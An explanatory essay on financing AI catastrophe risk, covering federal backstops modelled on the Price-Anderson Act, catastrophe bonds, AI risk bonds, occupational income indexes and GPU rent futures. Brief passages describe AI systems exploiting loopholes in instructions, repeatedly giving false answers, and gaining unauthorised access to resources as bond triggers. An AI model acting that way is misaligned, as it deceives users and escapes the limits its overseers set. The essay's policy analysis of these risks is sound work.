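Governments have often stepped in where private cover stops. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers would not cover nuclear power on their own, and the Act now runs until 2065. It arranges the money for an accident in layers:

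| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The plant's private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all reactors, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total |
| Above both | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

(*Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the second layer at about $13 billion, which appears to predate the regulator's 2023 adjustment for inflation.)

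No accident has yet been large enough to require the second layer. Owners would pay at most about $25 million per reactor a year, so it could take more than six years to collect the full amount. Owners are not liable for damage beyond the second layer. For that damage, the Act commits Congress only to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public, although many accounts describe the government as a third insurer.

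Nuclear plant owners all pay for a large accident at any plant, so they have a reason to watch one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that AI developers could form a mutual insurer for the same purpose and get further cover from catastrophe bonds. But the nuclear industry can spread the cost across about 95 reactors, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers. If six developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $2.5 billion, possibly while the disaster was lowering their share prices and forcing them to withdraw products.

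A reactor accident also happens in one known place. As CSIS points out, a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses with no common regulator, and someone would have to decide which losses belonged to the same event.

### Two plans for a federal layer

CSIS nevertheless proposes a federal backstop on the nuclear pattern, in which the government promises to pay losses above what private insurers and the industry cover. It mentions about $500 million for the private layer and tens of billions for an industry fund, but considers the exact sums less important than the order of payment. Although CSIS prefers the nuclear model in its recommendation, elsewhere in the report it calls for a backstop like the federal terrorism insurance programme, which has no industry fund comparable to the one built up through shared assessments in the nuclear system.

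Congress would prepare the law now but wait for better data on AI incidents before setting the terms. It is unclear how much data would be enough, since small incidents could accumulate for years without showing how likely a catastrophe is.

The law would also have to state which model failures count, how large the losses must be and who certifies the event. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court, with about $1.4 billion at stake, over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. They settled in January 2024, the day before a hearing in New Jersey's highest court.

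*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a federal programme that would cover disasters too large for private insurers and charge developers directly. Developers would have to pay a fee for each training run that used more than a set amount of computing. The fee would depend on the risk, so if experts put the chance that a model would cause a $500 billion disaster at 0.1%, the fee might be $500 million. Developers would pay before any disaster, so later bankruptcy would not let them escape the charge.

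Trout would estimate the risk by surveying outside experts and the developers, and would reward them using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose respondents predict that 20% will put the chance of a disaster above 1%, but 35% do. In the standard version, that answer scores ln(0.35/0.20), or 0.56, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.65/0.80), or −0.21. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it expect, so each person can expect to score best by answering honestly.

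A developer would still save money by understating the danger, so Trout suggests ignoring each developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. The more serious problem is that the method rewards honesty, not accuracy. If most experts sincerely misjudge the risk, the fee will be wrong, and there may be no disaster to reveal the mistake. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

Part of the money would go to safety research through a formula called quadratic financing. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project gets (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)², or $16 million, of which the government provides $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several developers want, although they could cheat by agreeing to fund one another's projects.

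### Does a backstop subsidise danger?

If the government pays for the worst outcomes, developers can take risks at public expense. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that state-supported compensation could leave the public with the losses and companies with the profits, and might encourage countries to compete by weakening their rules. Suppose a $200 billion disaster has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year, and the industry pays the first $15 billion while the government pays the rest. The government's expected cost is $370 million a year, and if it charges nothing for this cover, it gives the industry a subsidy worth at least that much. The federal terrorism programme charges insurers no premium in advance, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites evidence that the programme has created moral hazard.

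Trout replies that the government is exposed anyway, since it could not credibly refuse to help after a disaster that closed banks or hospitals, and so may as well collect a fee beforehand. This is a good argument for a fee but a weaker one for a guarantee. Emergency aid can go to victims while the developer's owners lose everything, whereas a guarantee that limits the developer's liability also protects its owners.

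A fee reduces danger only if it falls when a developer becomes safer. The government used to charge nuclear plants according to their maximum power output, so an operator could pay less only by building a smaller plant. Trout criticises those fees for this reason, but a fee based on computing could have the same defect. It would reward smaller models rather than safer ones unless the experts also judged each developer's precautions.

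The government could also require developers to meet safety standards before they qualify for a backstop. CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations to check AI systems against such standards, in a report sponsored by Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea. Connecticut will license up to five of these organisations in a trial from July 2027. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a company that passed such a check was not liable for the harms the check covered, unless a victim had strong evidence of deliberate misconduct, false statements to the checkers or concealed risks. A company that had only been careless could then owe its victims nothing, in which case neither its insurers nor a backstop that covered only legal liability would have to pay.

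## How would an AI catastrophe bond work?

A catastrophe bond collects money from investors in advance and pays it to the party that bought the cover if a specified disaster happens. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. They are a natural candidate for AI risks, which insurers are reluctant to cover because one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. So far, AI catastrophe bonds exist only as proposals.

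### Following the money

In December 2025 the British insurer Beazley, which covers businesses against hacking and computer failures, used a bond to obtain $300 million of cover for itself. Artemis' *PoleStar Re Ltd. (Series 2026-1)* (2025), an entry in a trade publication's directory, gives the terms. Beazley was the sponsor, meaning the party that wants cover. The money moves in five steps:

1. PoleStar Re, a company in Bermuda, agrees to cover some of Beazley's losses. It is a special purpose vehicle, which exists only to issue such bonds.
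2. PoleStar Re sells $300 million of notes to investors and holds the proceeds as collateral. Vehicles of this kind usually keep their collateral in very safe assets, such as US government debt.
3. Beazley pays PoleStar Re a yearly premium, which goes to the investors along with the interest on the collateral. The two payments together are the coupon. The premium alone, as a percentage of the cover, is the spread.
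4. If a single cyber event costs Beazley more than an agreed amount, PoleStar Re pays Beazley out of the collateral, and the investors lose that money. This condition is the trigger.
5. If no such event happens by the end of 2028, the investors get their money back.

The notes come in three classes with different levels of risk:

| Class | Size | Beazley's losses covered | Expected loss per year | Spread | Spread divided by expected loss |
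|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $140 million | $1 billion to $1.4 billion | 0.82% | 7% | 8.5 |
| B | $100 million | $600 million to $1 billion | 1.31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| C | $60 million | $500 million to $600 million | 2.05% | 10.5% | 5.1 |

Suppose one attack costs Beazley $800 million, and each class pays in proportion to how much of its range the losses fill. Class C pays its full $60 million, Class B pays half of its $100 million and Class A pays nothing, so Beazley receives $110 million. Beazley pays about $25 million a year for all $300 million of cover. Its modelled average recovery is under $4 million a year.

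PoleStar Re already holds the money it would pay Beazley after an attack, which removes most of the counterparty risk. The remaining risk is that the collateral loses value. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it left four catastrophe bonds whose collateral it had guaranteed short of money, although no natural disaster had triggered them. Sponsors have used safer collateral since then.

Full collateral is wasteful when losses are independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 firms, a bond would need the whole $1 billion, while an insurer could manage with about $20 million. But if all the firms use the same AI model, the insurer needs $1 billion too. A bond therefore suits AI losses that hit many firms at once, which insurers find hardest to cover.

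### Two designs for AI

In the proposal that AI Frontiers published in January 2026, AI developers would sponsor the bonds without an insurer in between. The safety index that sets each developer's surcharge would draw on tests and audits like those that research groups such as METR and Apollo Research have developed. Regulators could require a minimum amount of cover before they license a developer.

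A second design from 2026, AI risk bonds, covers harm from "rogue" behaviour in today's systems, such as exploiting a loophole in an instruction or repeatedly giving false answers where accuracy matters. It does not cover the most extreme disasters.

| | AI Frontiers' bond | AI risk bond |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Developers of the most advanced models | Any organisation that builds or deploys an AI system |
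| Main aim | Cover very large disasters and reward safer developers | Compensate victims of unpredictable AI behaviour and reward safer developers |
| Trigger | A court award, a measured event, industry-wide losses or a mixture | Whatever bad outcome the sponsor defines before the sale |
| Reward for safety | A surcharge that changes with the index | A lower yield, if auditors rate the system well |
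| Destination of the payout | Losses from the disaster | Victims, directly from the collateral |

The last row matters if a developer goes bankrupt, because a payout made to the developer rather than directly to victims could end up with the developer's banks and suppliers. AI Frontiers does not settle this point.

The case for AI risk bonds includes a small mathematical model. An AI system has an uncertain effect on the world, which can be good or bad, and investors lose everything if the effect is worse than a threshold τ. They believe that this will happen with probability

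q = 1 / (1 + e^((μ − τ)/s))

Here μ is the average effect they expect and s measures how uncertain they are about it. If μ is 1, τ is −3 and s is 1.25, in arbitrary units, then q is 3.9%. If the developer explains its system better and s falls to 1, q falls to 1.8%. With a risk-free return of 4% and a fairly cautious investor, the spread in the model falls from about 17% to 7%. A developer can therefore save money by being open, even if its system becomes no safer.

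These spreads are too high to take literally, because each investor in the model puts all of their money into either the bond or the safe asset. The model also holds μ fixed when the developer discloses more, but disclosure could reveal that a system is more dangerous than investors thought. A developer that knew this would have a reason to withhold the information.

The larger problem is that the sponsor can choose its own trigger. A more extreme threshold makes a payout less likely, so investors should accept a lower yield. The formula proposed by the designers of AI risk bonds implies this, yet they expect investors to demand a higher yield when a trigger is too narrow. Suppose a developer of medical software chose a trigger that required 10,000 deaths in one week. The bond would be cheap for the developer and investors would be happy to hold it, but patients would have almost no protection.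 Investors might well demand a higher yield for a vague trigger, since they could not tell when they would lose their money. But the market gives a sponsor no reason to choose a broad trigger, so a regulator would have to set a minimum breadth.

### What the cover would cost

To get from its guess of a 2% expected loss to a price, AI Frontiers applies a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6, somewhat above the range of 2 to 5 that it takes from Artemis' data on past bonds:

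2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

This counts the expected loss twice. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) defines the multiple as the spread, which already includes the expected loss, divided by the expected loss. In the second quarter of 2026, the average spread was 6.63%, 3.74 percentage points above the average expected loss. The average expected loss was therefore 2.89%, and 6.63 divided by 2.89 gives 2.29, the average multiple that Artemis reports. By this definition, AI Frontiers' multiples of 4 to 6 imply a price of 8% to 12%.

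AI Frontiers assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. The correction increases how much cover this buys:

| | As published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly price | 10% to 14% | 8% to 12% |
| Price divided by expected loss | 5 to 7 | 4 to 6 |
| Cover for $50 million a year | about $350 million to $500 million | about $420 million to $625 million |

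However, the corrected price may be too low. A fixed multiple of the expected loss is a poor guide, because investors demand a higher multiple when the expected loss is smaller (Bodoff and Gan, 2021). A better guide is a bond for another new technological risk with a similar expected loss, such as Class C of Beazley's cyber bond, which had an expected loss of 2.05% and paid 10.5%. At that price, $50 million a year would buy about $476 million of cover. Investors would probably demand a higher price for AI risk, because cyber risk can at least be modelled from years of insurance claims. AI Frontiers' published range could therefore be about right, despite the mistake in the formula.

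Beazley's spread seems to include a premium for novelty. Bonds that paid between 9% and 11% in the second quarter of 2026 had an average multiple of about 2.6, which implies an expected loss of roughly 4%. Class C paid about the same for half the modelled risk. Part of the gap arose because prices across the market fell between Beazley's deal and that quarter. Opinions differ on the rest. Executives at Gallagher Securities, which helped arrange Beazley's bond, saw little or no novelty premium left in the deals of late 2025, according to Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded*. The rating agency AM Best thinks the premium has shrunk but not disappeared, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*.

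Either way, the uncertainty about the 2% matters much more than the arithmetic. Artemis' *Expected Loss* warns that even a specialist firm's estimate is only a modelled interpretation of the chance of a loss, and AI Frontiers' 2% does not come from a model. If the true figure were 5%, a bond that paid 10.5% would give investors only about twice their average losses, without allowing for the chance that 5% was also too low.

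### What would a rich developer gain?

A developer that paid $10 million a year would get roughly $80 million to $125 million of cover at the corrected price. Anthropic earns that much in less than a day. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, according to an unconfirmed figure. That is more than 200 times the largest sum in the table, which is meant to cover five developers. The $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November is 130 times that sum.

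The bond would also be a poor bargain for such a company. It would recover only about $2 million a year on average, so it would lose about $8 million a year to avoid a loss it could easily cover itself. Beazley has a better reason to buy, because an insurer has to hold capital against possible claims, and reinsurance reduces how much it needs.

Victims might still benefit from a bond because its collateral would stay in a separate vehicle, whereas a developer can spend its own cash before a disaster. Anthropic, for example, has committed far more to future computing than it holds in cash. A bond would also give the public a price for the risk, and it could be useful to a small developer with little cash. But none of this gives a large developer much reason to arrange one voluntarily, so the idea probably depends on regulators requiring cover and setting the amount.

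Investors would have to demand much more than AI Frontiers' starting figure. At the corrected price, $10 billion of cover for one developer would cost $800 million to $1.2 billion a year. Anthropic could afford that at its current revenue of about $17 billion a quarter, and even a 10% discount for good safety practices would save it around $100 million a year.

### What should release the money?

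Most catastrophe bonds depend on the sponsor's own losses. Artemis reports that these indemnity triggers accounted for 81% of the bonds sold in the second quarter of 2026 by value. Another 15% used an index of losses across the insurance industry. Only about 3% had a parametric trigger, which depends on a physical measurement such as wind speed. AI Frontiers considers three triggers for AI:

| Trigger | Speed | Basis risk | Likely disputes |
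|---|---|---|---|
| Court award against the developer | Years, with appeals | Low for the developer, but high for victims who have no legal claim | Who caused the harm and who must pay for it |
| Measured event | Weeks | High, because the measurement may not match the damage | Few after the event, if an outsider does the measuring |
| AI losses across the industry | Months or longer | Moderate, because one firm can suffer badly while the total stays low | Which losses AI caused |

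If the bond paid out on a court award, the payout would closely match the developer's liability, but litigation can outlast the bond. Beazley's investors committed their money for three years. If an AI disaster happened in the second year and the last appeal ended in the seventh, the vehicle would have to keep their money for years after the bond was due to end. Investors would charge for the extra time, and victims wouldn't be paid until the appeals ended.

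Jamaica's storm bond shows how a parametric trigger can both fail and succeed. The World Bank arranged the $150 million bond, whose payout depended on a hurricane's position and central air pressure. Hurricane Beryl did serious damage in July 2024, but its pressure was not low enough to trigger any payout. Hurricane Melissa hit in October 2025 with much lower pressure, and the World Bank confirmed a full payout the following month. Jamaica bought a new $200 million bond in May 2026.

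A measurement like air pressure is harder to find for AI. AI Frontiers suggests triggering the bond when an AI system gains unauthorised access to more than a set amount of resources. That could happen without hurting anyone, and investors would then lose money with no victims to compensate. A badly designed medical model could also kill people without acquiring any resources. The developer may be the only party with the records needed to check what happened, whereas outsiders can measure a hurricane's air pressure themselves.

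An industry index avoids the question of which developer was at fault. PCS, a part of the data company Verisk, already compiles estimates of insured losses from cyber events, and something similar might work for AI. But an index of insured losses would leave out any losses that insurers had excluded from their policies. As more insurers excluded AI, the index would increasingly understate the damage, and the bond would become less likely to pay. An index of all economic losses would avoid this problem, but it would require many more estimates and so lead to more disputes.

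AI Frontiers suggests a mixture in which a measured event moves the collateral into escrow and a court later decides whether to release it. This would stop the money from going back to investors before a case was over. However, victims who need money quickly would still have to wait for the court. If the measurement missed a disaster, the collateral would never go into escrow at all. A better mixture for victims might pay a small fixed part immediately and keep the rest for proven claims.

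A trigger also has to define a single event. Beazley's bond pays only if losses from one occurrence exceed $500 million. In July 2026 the investment manager Man Group cited the single-occurrence requirement and the $500 million threshold as protection for investors against Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*. The same terms leave Beazley, the sponsor, exposed to many smaller losses. If AI made attacks easier and Beazley suffered twenty separate losses of $100 million, it would lose $2 billion and the bond would pay nothing.

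### What happened to the pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds are the best-known case of a badly chosen trigger. In 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of these bonds to provide money for poor countries if an outbreak occurred. One class, of $225 million, covered influenza and coronaviruses and paid investors a benchmark interest rate plus 6.5% a year. The other, of $95 million, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several other diseases and paid the benchmark plus 11.1%. The Bank arranged another $105 million of cover through derivatives.

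The trigger combined the number of deaths, the spread between countries and the growth of the outbreak. An Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people. The bonds paid nothing, because they required at least 20 deaths in a second country and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda.

COVID-19 did trigger the bonds, but slowly. The terms required that 12 weeks pass from the start of the outbreak and that cases in poorer countries be growing fast enough. The outbreak met the last condition on 31 March 2020, when more than 35,000 people had died worldwide. The bonds and derivatives together paid about $196 million to 64 countries, an average of $3 million each. The Bank then dropped its plan for a second set of bonds.

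Full collateral worked as intended, since the money was there and the investors did lose it. But the payout conditions required an outbreak to have already become a disaster, and the money would have done more good earlier. An AI bond could repeat this mistake. For example, if its trigger required damage at 100 firms in two countries, an AI-run attack on one national power grid might not count.

Beazley sponsored the first cyber bond in January 2023 and had $670 million of them by the end of 2025, according to Reinsurance News. No cyber bond paid out after the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, so it is still unclear how well their triggers would work in a disaster. Their sale does show that investors will cover a man-made technological risk if an insurer with its own claims data stands between them and thousands of individual customers.

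They also show that sponsors may lose interest when cheaper cover is available. By September 2026 nobody had issued a new cyber bond that year in the main institutional market, because ordinary reinsurance had become so cheap, according to *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (Artemis, 2026). Beazley returned in November, seeking at least $200 million more, according to *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond* (Evans, 2026). AI developers have no cheap reinsurance, so they might be steadier customers if they wanted the cover at all.

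### Would investors buy an AI bond?

Investors like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes do not usually coincide with stock market crashes. A broad index of the bonds returned 7.7% a year from February 2002 to March 2026, with little correlation to other investments, according to Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu* (2026). AI Frontiers acknowledges that an AI disaster, by contrast, would probably also make AI shares fall.

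The pricing formula from the start gives a rough estimate of this cost. If an investor with risk aversion of 4 consumes 10% less after the disaster, a dollar is then worth about 1.5 times as much to them as usual, so they would want about 3% a year for an expected loss of 2%. If their consumption fell by 25%, they would want a little over 6%. Both figures are below the 8% to 12% that the bond would pay, so the correlation with markets makes the bond more expensive but does not rule it out.

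AI Frontiers suggests that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but a full hedge would cost too much. If AI shares fell by half in a disaster that wiped out a $100 bond, an investor would need to have sold $200 of borrowed AI shares to make up the loss. If the shares rose by 10% in a year without a disaster, the investor would lose $20, more than the bond's spread, although interest on the sale proceeds would recover part of that loss. If AI started to replace workers and AI shares rose by 150%, as they do in Chen's model, the investor would lose $300. A smaller bet would cost less but leave most of the loss uncovered.

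A developer could improve its safety index score by preparing for the tests, without making its systems safer in ways the tests don't measure. If developers paid for their own audits, auditors might also score them leniently to keep their business. AI Frontiers compares the index to credit ratings, but rating agencies paid by issuers gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2008.

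Under the proposal for AI risk bonds, a neutral body would assign auditors in rotation, auditors could not sell other services to the same developer, and an oversight board would check a random sample of their reports. These rules would reduce the auditors' conflict of interest, but they would not help an honest auditor measure the chance of a disaster that has never happened. A high score would therefore mostly show that a developer follows accepted practice.

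AI Frontiers argues that even a failed sale would be useful, since it would suggest that the danger is greater than developers or regulators assumed. But investors could also refuse to buy because the trigger was unclear, they expected lawsuits, or nobody had modelled the risk, and observers couldn't tell from the failed sale alone which reason applied.

The size of the catastrophe bond market limits how much damage AI bonds could cover. Investors held $67.6 billion of catastrophe bonds in late November 2026, according to Artemis' *Catastrophe Bonds, ILS, Reinsurance, Risk Transfer*. *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans, 2026) reported that the total had first passed $66 billion that month. The market could easily absorb a $500 million AI bond, since the American insurer State Farm sold $1.5 billion of bonds in a single deal in May. AI Frontiers hopes for $3 billion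 to $5 billion within years, or up to 7% of today's market, which is possible if investors accept the risk. But cover for a $100 billion disaster would need more money than all existing catastrophe bonds combined, and investors hold those bonds to spread their money across many disasters.

### Bonds for data centres are something else

Much of the discussion of catastrophe bonds and AI in 2026 has focused on protecting the data centres that run AI systems. Singh reports in *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* that insurers were considering bonds of up to $1 billion for a single data centre or a group, mainly against earthquakes and hurricanes. They planned separate investment vehicles for cyberattacks and business interruption. The demand comes largely from banks that lend for construction and cannot get enough ordinary insurance.

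The Greek business website Newmoney reported in September that the first dedicated bond might appear within 12 to 18 months. Specialists already have good models of hurricanes and earthquakes, so these bonds avoid the main difficulty of pricing AI risk. Size is a greater problem, because a single large site can have an insured value of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Newmoney. In Mondaq's *Commingling Of Risks* (2026), Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on catastrophe bonds, expects investors to take only part of the risk, because they must put up the full amount while a reinsurer can promise more than it holds.

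These bonds would compensate the owners and lenders if a storm destroyed their buildings, but they would pay nothing to people left without electricity if the computers inside helped to shut down a distant power grid.

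## What could an index, future or event contract on AI pay out on?

A household cannot sponsor a catastrophe bond, but it could trade a contract whose value depends on a published number, such as average pay in its occupation. Stock markets let people share the risks of company profits, but most people's largest asset is their future pay. In *Macro Markets* (1993), the economist Robert Shiller proposed that exchanges trade contracts on national incomes, the earnings of occupational groups and house prices.

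### How Shiller's contracts would settle

Nobody can deliver a nation's wages, and the risk to them has no end date. Shiller therefore designed a cash-settled future that never expires, an idea that crypto exchanges later adapted for the perpetual futures described earlier. In each period the seller pays the buyer

payment = (f₁ − f₀) + (d₁ − r × f₀)

Here f₀ and f₁ are the contract's prices at the start and end of the period, d₁ is the income the index measures, and r is the interest rate. If the result is negative, the buyer pays the seller.

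Suppose a contract follows a thousandth of translators' average yearly pay. Average pay is $60,000, so d is $60. If the interest rate is 6% and nobody expects pay to change, the contract is worth about $1,000, and in an ordinary year neither side pays anything. Then AI permanently cuts translators' pay by 20%. d falls to $48 and the contract's price falls to $800, so the seller receives $200 + $12, or $212. A translator who had sold 1,000 contracts would receive $212,000. Of this, $12,000 replaces the pay lost that year, and the other $200,000, invested at 6%, earns the $12,000 lost in each later year.

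The same contract could ruin the translator if pay in the occupation rose. After a 20% rise, they would owe $212,000 almost immediately but earn the extra money only over many years. A broker would demand a large deposit against a position worth $1 million, and a worker cannot pledge future labour as security. Shiller expected insurers and similar firms to deal with this by selling simple policies to individuals and hedging themselves on the exchange. One such policy, which he called livelihood insurance in *The New Financial Order* (2003), would pay out when an index of the customer's occupation fell, and the customer could lose no more than the premium. Nobody could collect by working less, because one person's pay hardly affects the index.

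Selling a contract on national income protects against a recession. But in Chen's model the household gets poorer while total consumption rises, so it would have to buy the contract, because selling would add to its losses. Kamstra and Shiller proposed in 2009 that governments sell "trills", bonds that pay a trillionth of national output each year. A trill would be a weak hedge in Chen's model, since its payout would rise by only half while AI dividends more than tripled. But national output includes the income of private firms and of firms not yet founded, which no share index can include.

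### Why few of these markets lasted

In May 2006 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange listed futures on house prices in ten American cities, using indexes that Shiller had developed with Karl Case. American house prices then fell by about a quarter. The contracts covered this kind of loss, but very few people had used them for protection. In 2002 Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank began auctioning options on statistics such as monthly job growth, and that market closed after about five years.

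One difficulty is that most hedgers want the same side of the trade. Homeowners want protection against falling house prices, and few people have an equally strong reason to offer it. Speculators can take the other side, but they avoid markets with little trading because they may be unable to close their positions, and their absence keeps trading low. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market*, gives the example of an exchange that tried to create futures for California almonds, but the industry struggled to agree on a standard and too few speculators came.

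The party that owes the payout may also control the statistic that triggers it. When Argentina restructured its debt in 2005, it gave creditors securities that paid out if the economy grew fast enough. The government later changed the base year of its statistics, and the growth it reported for 2013 fell short of the threshold. In 2023 a London court ruled that Argentina owed the holders about €1.3 billion.

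### Four measures for AI

A contract on AI could use at least four kinds of measure:

| Measure | Who would want protection | Who might take the other side | What it tracks | How someone could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index of AI shares | Workers, by buying | Founders who want to lock in their gains | Displacement, if listed firms are the winners | Influence which firms the index includes |
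| Rent of AI chips | AI developers, by buying | Data centre owners | The cost of computing | Report unusual deals or change list prices |
| Jobs or pay in exposed occupations | Workers, by selling | Employers whose wage bills would fall | Displacement | Rename jobs or alter official statistics |
| A stated event | Businesses and insurers, by buying | Investors who accept disaster risk | A bounded disaster | Cause, hide or mislabel the event |

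An index of AI shares has most of the same merits and faults as the shares themselves. Its one advantage is that a founder could sell futures on the index without giving up votes, which would supply the seller that Chen's model lacks. Lock-up agreements usually forbid such hedges until the lock-up ends. Traders already take similar positions on single companies. Daily trading in Kalshi's perpetual future on Nvidia passed $100 million in November, according to BigGo Finance's *Money Pours Into Kalshi's Perpetual Stock Futures* (2026).

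### Employment and wages

A contract on jobs exposed to AI would track displacement most directly, and both workers and the businesses that pay them would have reason to trade it. For example, a publisher that spends $5 million a year on translation gains when translators' pay falls. It could promise translators part of that gain, and in return they would pay the publisher if their pay rose.

Average pay would be a dangerous choice of index because it can rise when workers lose their jobs. Suppose an occupation has 50 juniors who earn $40,000 and 50 seniors who earn $80,000, and AI replaces all the juniors. Average pay rises from $60,000 to $80,000, although the group's total earnings fall by a third. Workers who had sold the index as a hedge would then owe money, even if they had lost their jobs. An index of total earnings would avoid this problem, but it would also fall if people left for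 better work. Shiller and Schneider (1998) built trial indexes from records that follow the same people over time, and grouped jobs that people often move between.

Official data are also slow. The American government publishes pay for detailed occupations once a year, roughly a year after collecting the figures, and a worker who has lost their job may not be able to wait that long. One employer could hardly move a national index, but many could change it unintentionally by giving the same work a new job title. Politicians could interfere with the data too. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the agency that publishes American job figures after it issued a weak report.

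### How much risk can an imperfect index remove?

Even a well-built index follows an occupation and not a person. If L is a worker's income loss, I is the payout on one contract and h is the number of contracts, the variance that remains is

Var(L − hI) = σ_L² − 2hρσ_Lσ_I + h²σ_I²

The loss and the payout have standard deviations σ_L and σ_I and correlation ρ. The variance is lowest when h = ρσ_L/σ_I, which leaves (1 − ρ²)σ_L². If the correlation is 0.5, the best hedge with a fixed number of contracts removes 0.5², or a quarter, of the variance.

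Suppose the worker's loss has a standard deviation of $10,000, each contract's payout has a standard deviation of $1,000, and the correlation between the two is 0.5. Buying five contracts reduces the standard deviation of the worker's net loss the most, to about $8,660. A worker who ignored the imperfect correlation might buy ten to match the full size of the loss. The standard deviation would then stay at $10,000, because the contracts would add as much risk as they removed.

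| Correlation with the worker's loss | Variance removed | Fall in standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 56% |

A policy that paid only after a large fall in the index might protect workers much better than these correlation figures suggest. In ordinary years, one person's pay depends mostly on illness, promotion and the fortunes of one employer, so it follows a national index only loosely. If AI displaced a whole occupation, that person's pay and the index would fall together. Past data cannot confirm this, since no such fall has happened.

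### The attempt to trade computing power

The measure closest to a large market is the rental price of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run AI. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that the world's AI computing provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. Rents are also volatile. Roberts reports figures from the research firm Allium showing that hourly prices can move by as much as 137% within a year.

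In May 2026 the exchange operator CME said it would list futures on GPU rents with Silicon Data, which compiles data on those rents. The same month, its rival ICE (2026) announced futures on an index from another data company, Ornn. On 11 August CME Group (2026) set a launch date of 5 October for its two contracts, pending review by the CFTC. One would track the hourly rent of Nvidia's H100 chip and the other that of the newer B200, and each would represent a month's rent.

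One contract covers the rent on one chip for a month, or about 730 hours, and is settled in cash, with no chips delivered. If a developer bought a contract at $2 an hour and the index ended at $3, it would receive about $730, which would cover the extra rent on the chip. A data centre owner could sell the same contract to lock in its income, as Dina (2026) explains in *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October*.

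In its request for comment on 19 August, the CFTC observed that most rents come from private deals, that prices differ greatly between suppliers and regions, and that dominant companies might be able to move the index. American exchanges may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". Suppose an index averages deals covering 100,000 hours, and a trader holds 10,000 contracts, or 7.3 million hours. The trader could spend $10,000 overpaying by $1 an hour for 10,000 of the hours in the index, which would raise the average by 10 cents and earn $730,000 on the contracts.

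The CFTC then extended its review twice. In September it added 45 days, to 9 November, because the contracts raised new or complex issues (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*, a Korean account of reporting by The Information). It had received more than 100 responses by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). In November it decided to take at least another 60 days, which would put the start of trading in early 2027 or later, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese account of Financial Times reporting. The CFTC did not comment. Despite the delays, the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, supports the idea, and has said that America cannot win the AI race without a strong derivatives market for computing, according to Reuters' *Kalshi in talks to raise funds at $65 billion valuation*.

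Trading began first in Europe. On 3 December 2026, Compute Desk (2026), another index company, announced that futures on the rental prices of four Nvidia chips had begun trading on an exchange regulated by Cyprus. Only professional traders admitted as members of the exchange can trade them.

### Kalshi's version

Kalshi already lets Americans bet on the rental price of chips through event contracts, which pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Bautzer (2026) reports in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, asked why CME's futures needed a long review when Kalshi already had a similar product.

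The two products pay differently, though. In August a Kalshi contract that paid $1 if the H200's average rent that month exceeded $5 an hour cost 30 cents. A developer that needs 10,000 hours and fears a rent of $7 could spend $6,000 on 20,000 contracts, which would pay $20,000, the extra cost at that rent. But they would also pay $20,000 at $5.01, when the extra cost is only $100, and at $9, when it is $40,000. A future bought at $5 for the same hours would cover the exact extra cost at all three rents, although the developer would owe money if the rent fell below $5.

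Kalshi's market is also tiny. Traders held about 517,000 open contracts in July, which could pay out at most $517,000, enough to rent about 140 chips for a month at $5 an hour each. Allium found that two days before a contract closed, its implied price was typically about 10% away from the final one. For a similar contract on H100 rents in April, the broker Robinhood showed 92 cents for "above $1.95" but 63 cents for "above $1.91", even though the second pays whenever the first does. At least one of those prices was probably out of date.

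Roberts quotes Darrell Duffie, a finance professor at Stanford, who doubts that Kalshi has the systems, or that its traders have the capital, to transfer large risks safely. Kalshi is in talks to raise money for a separate platform for compute futures, according to Reuters.

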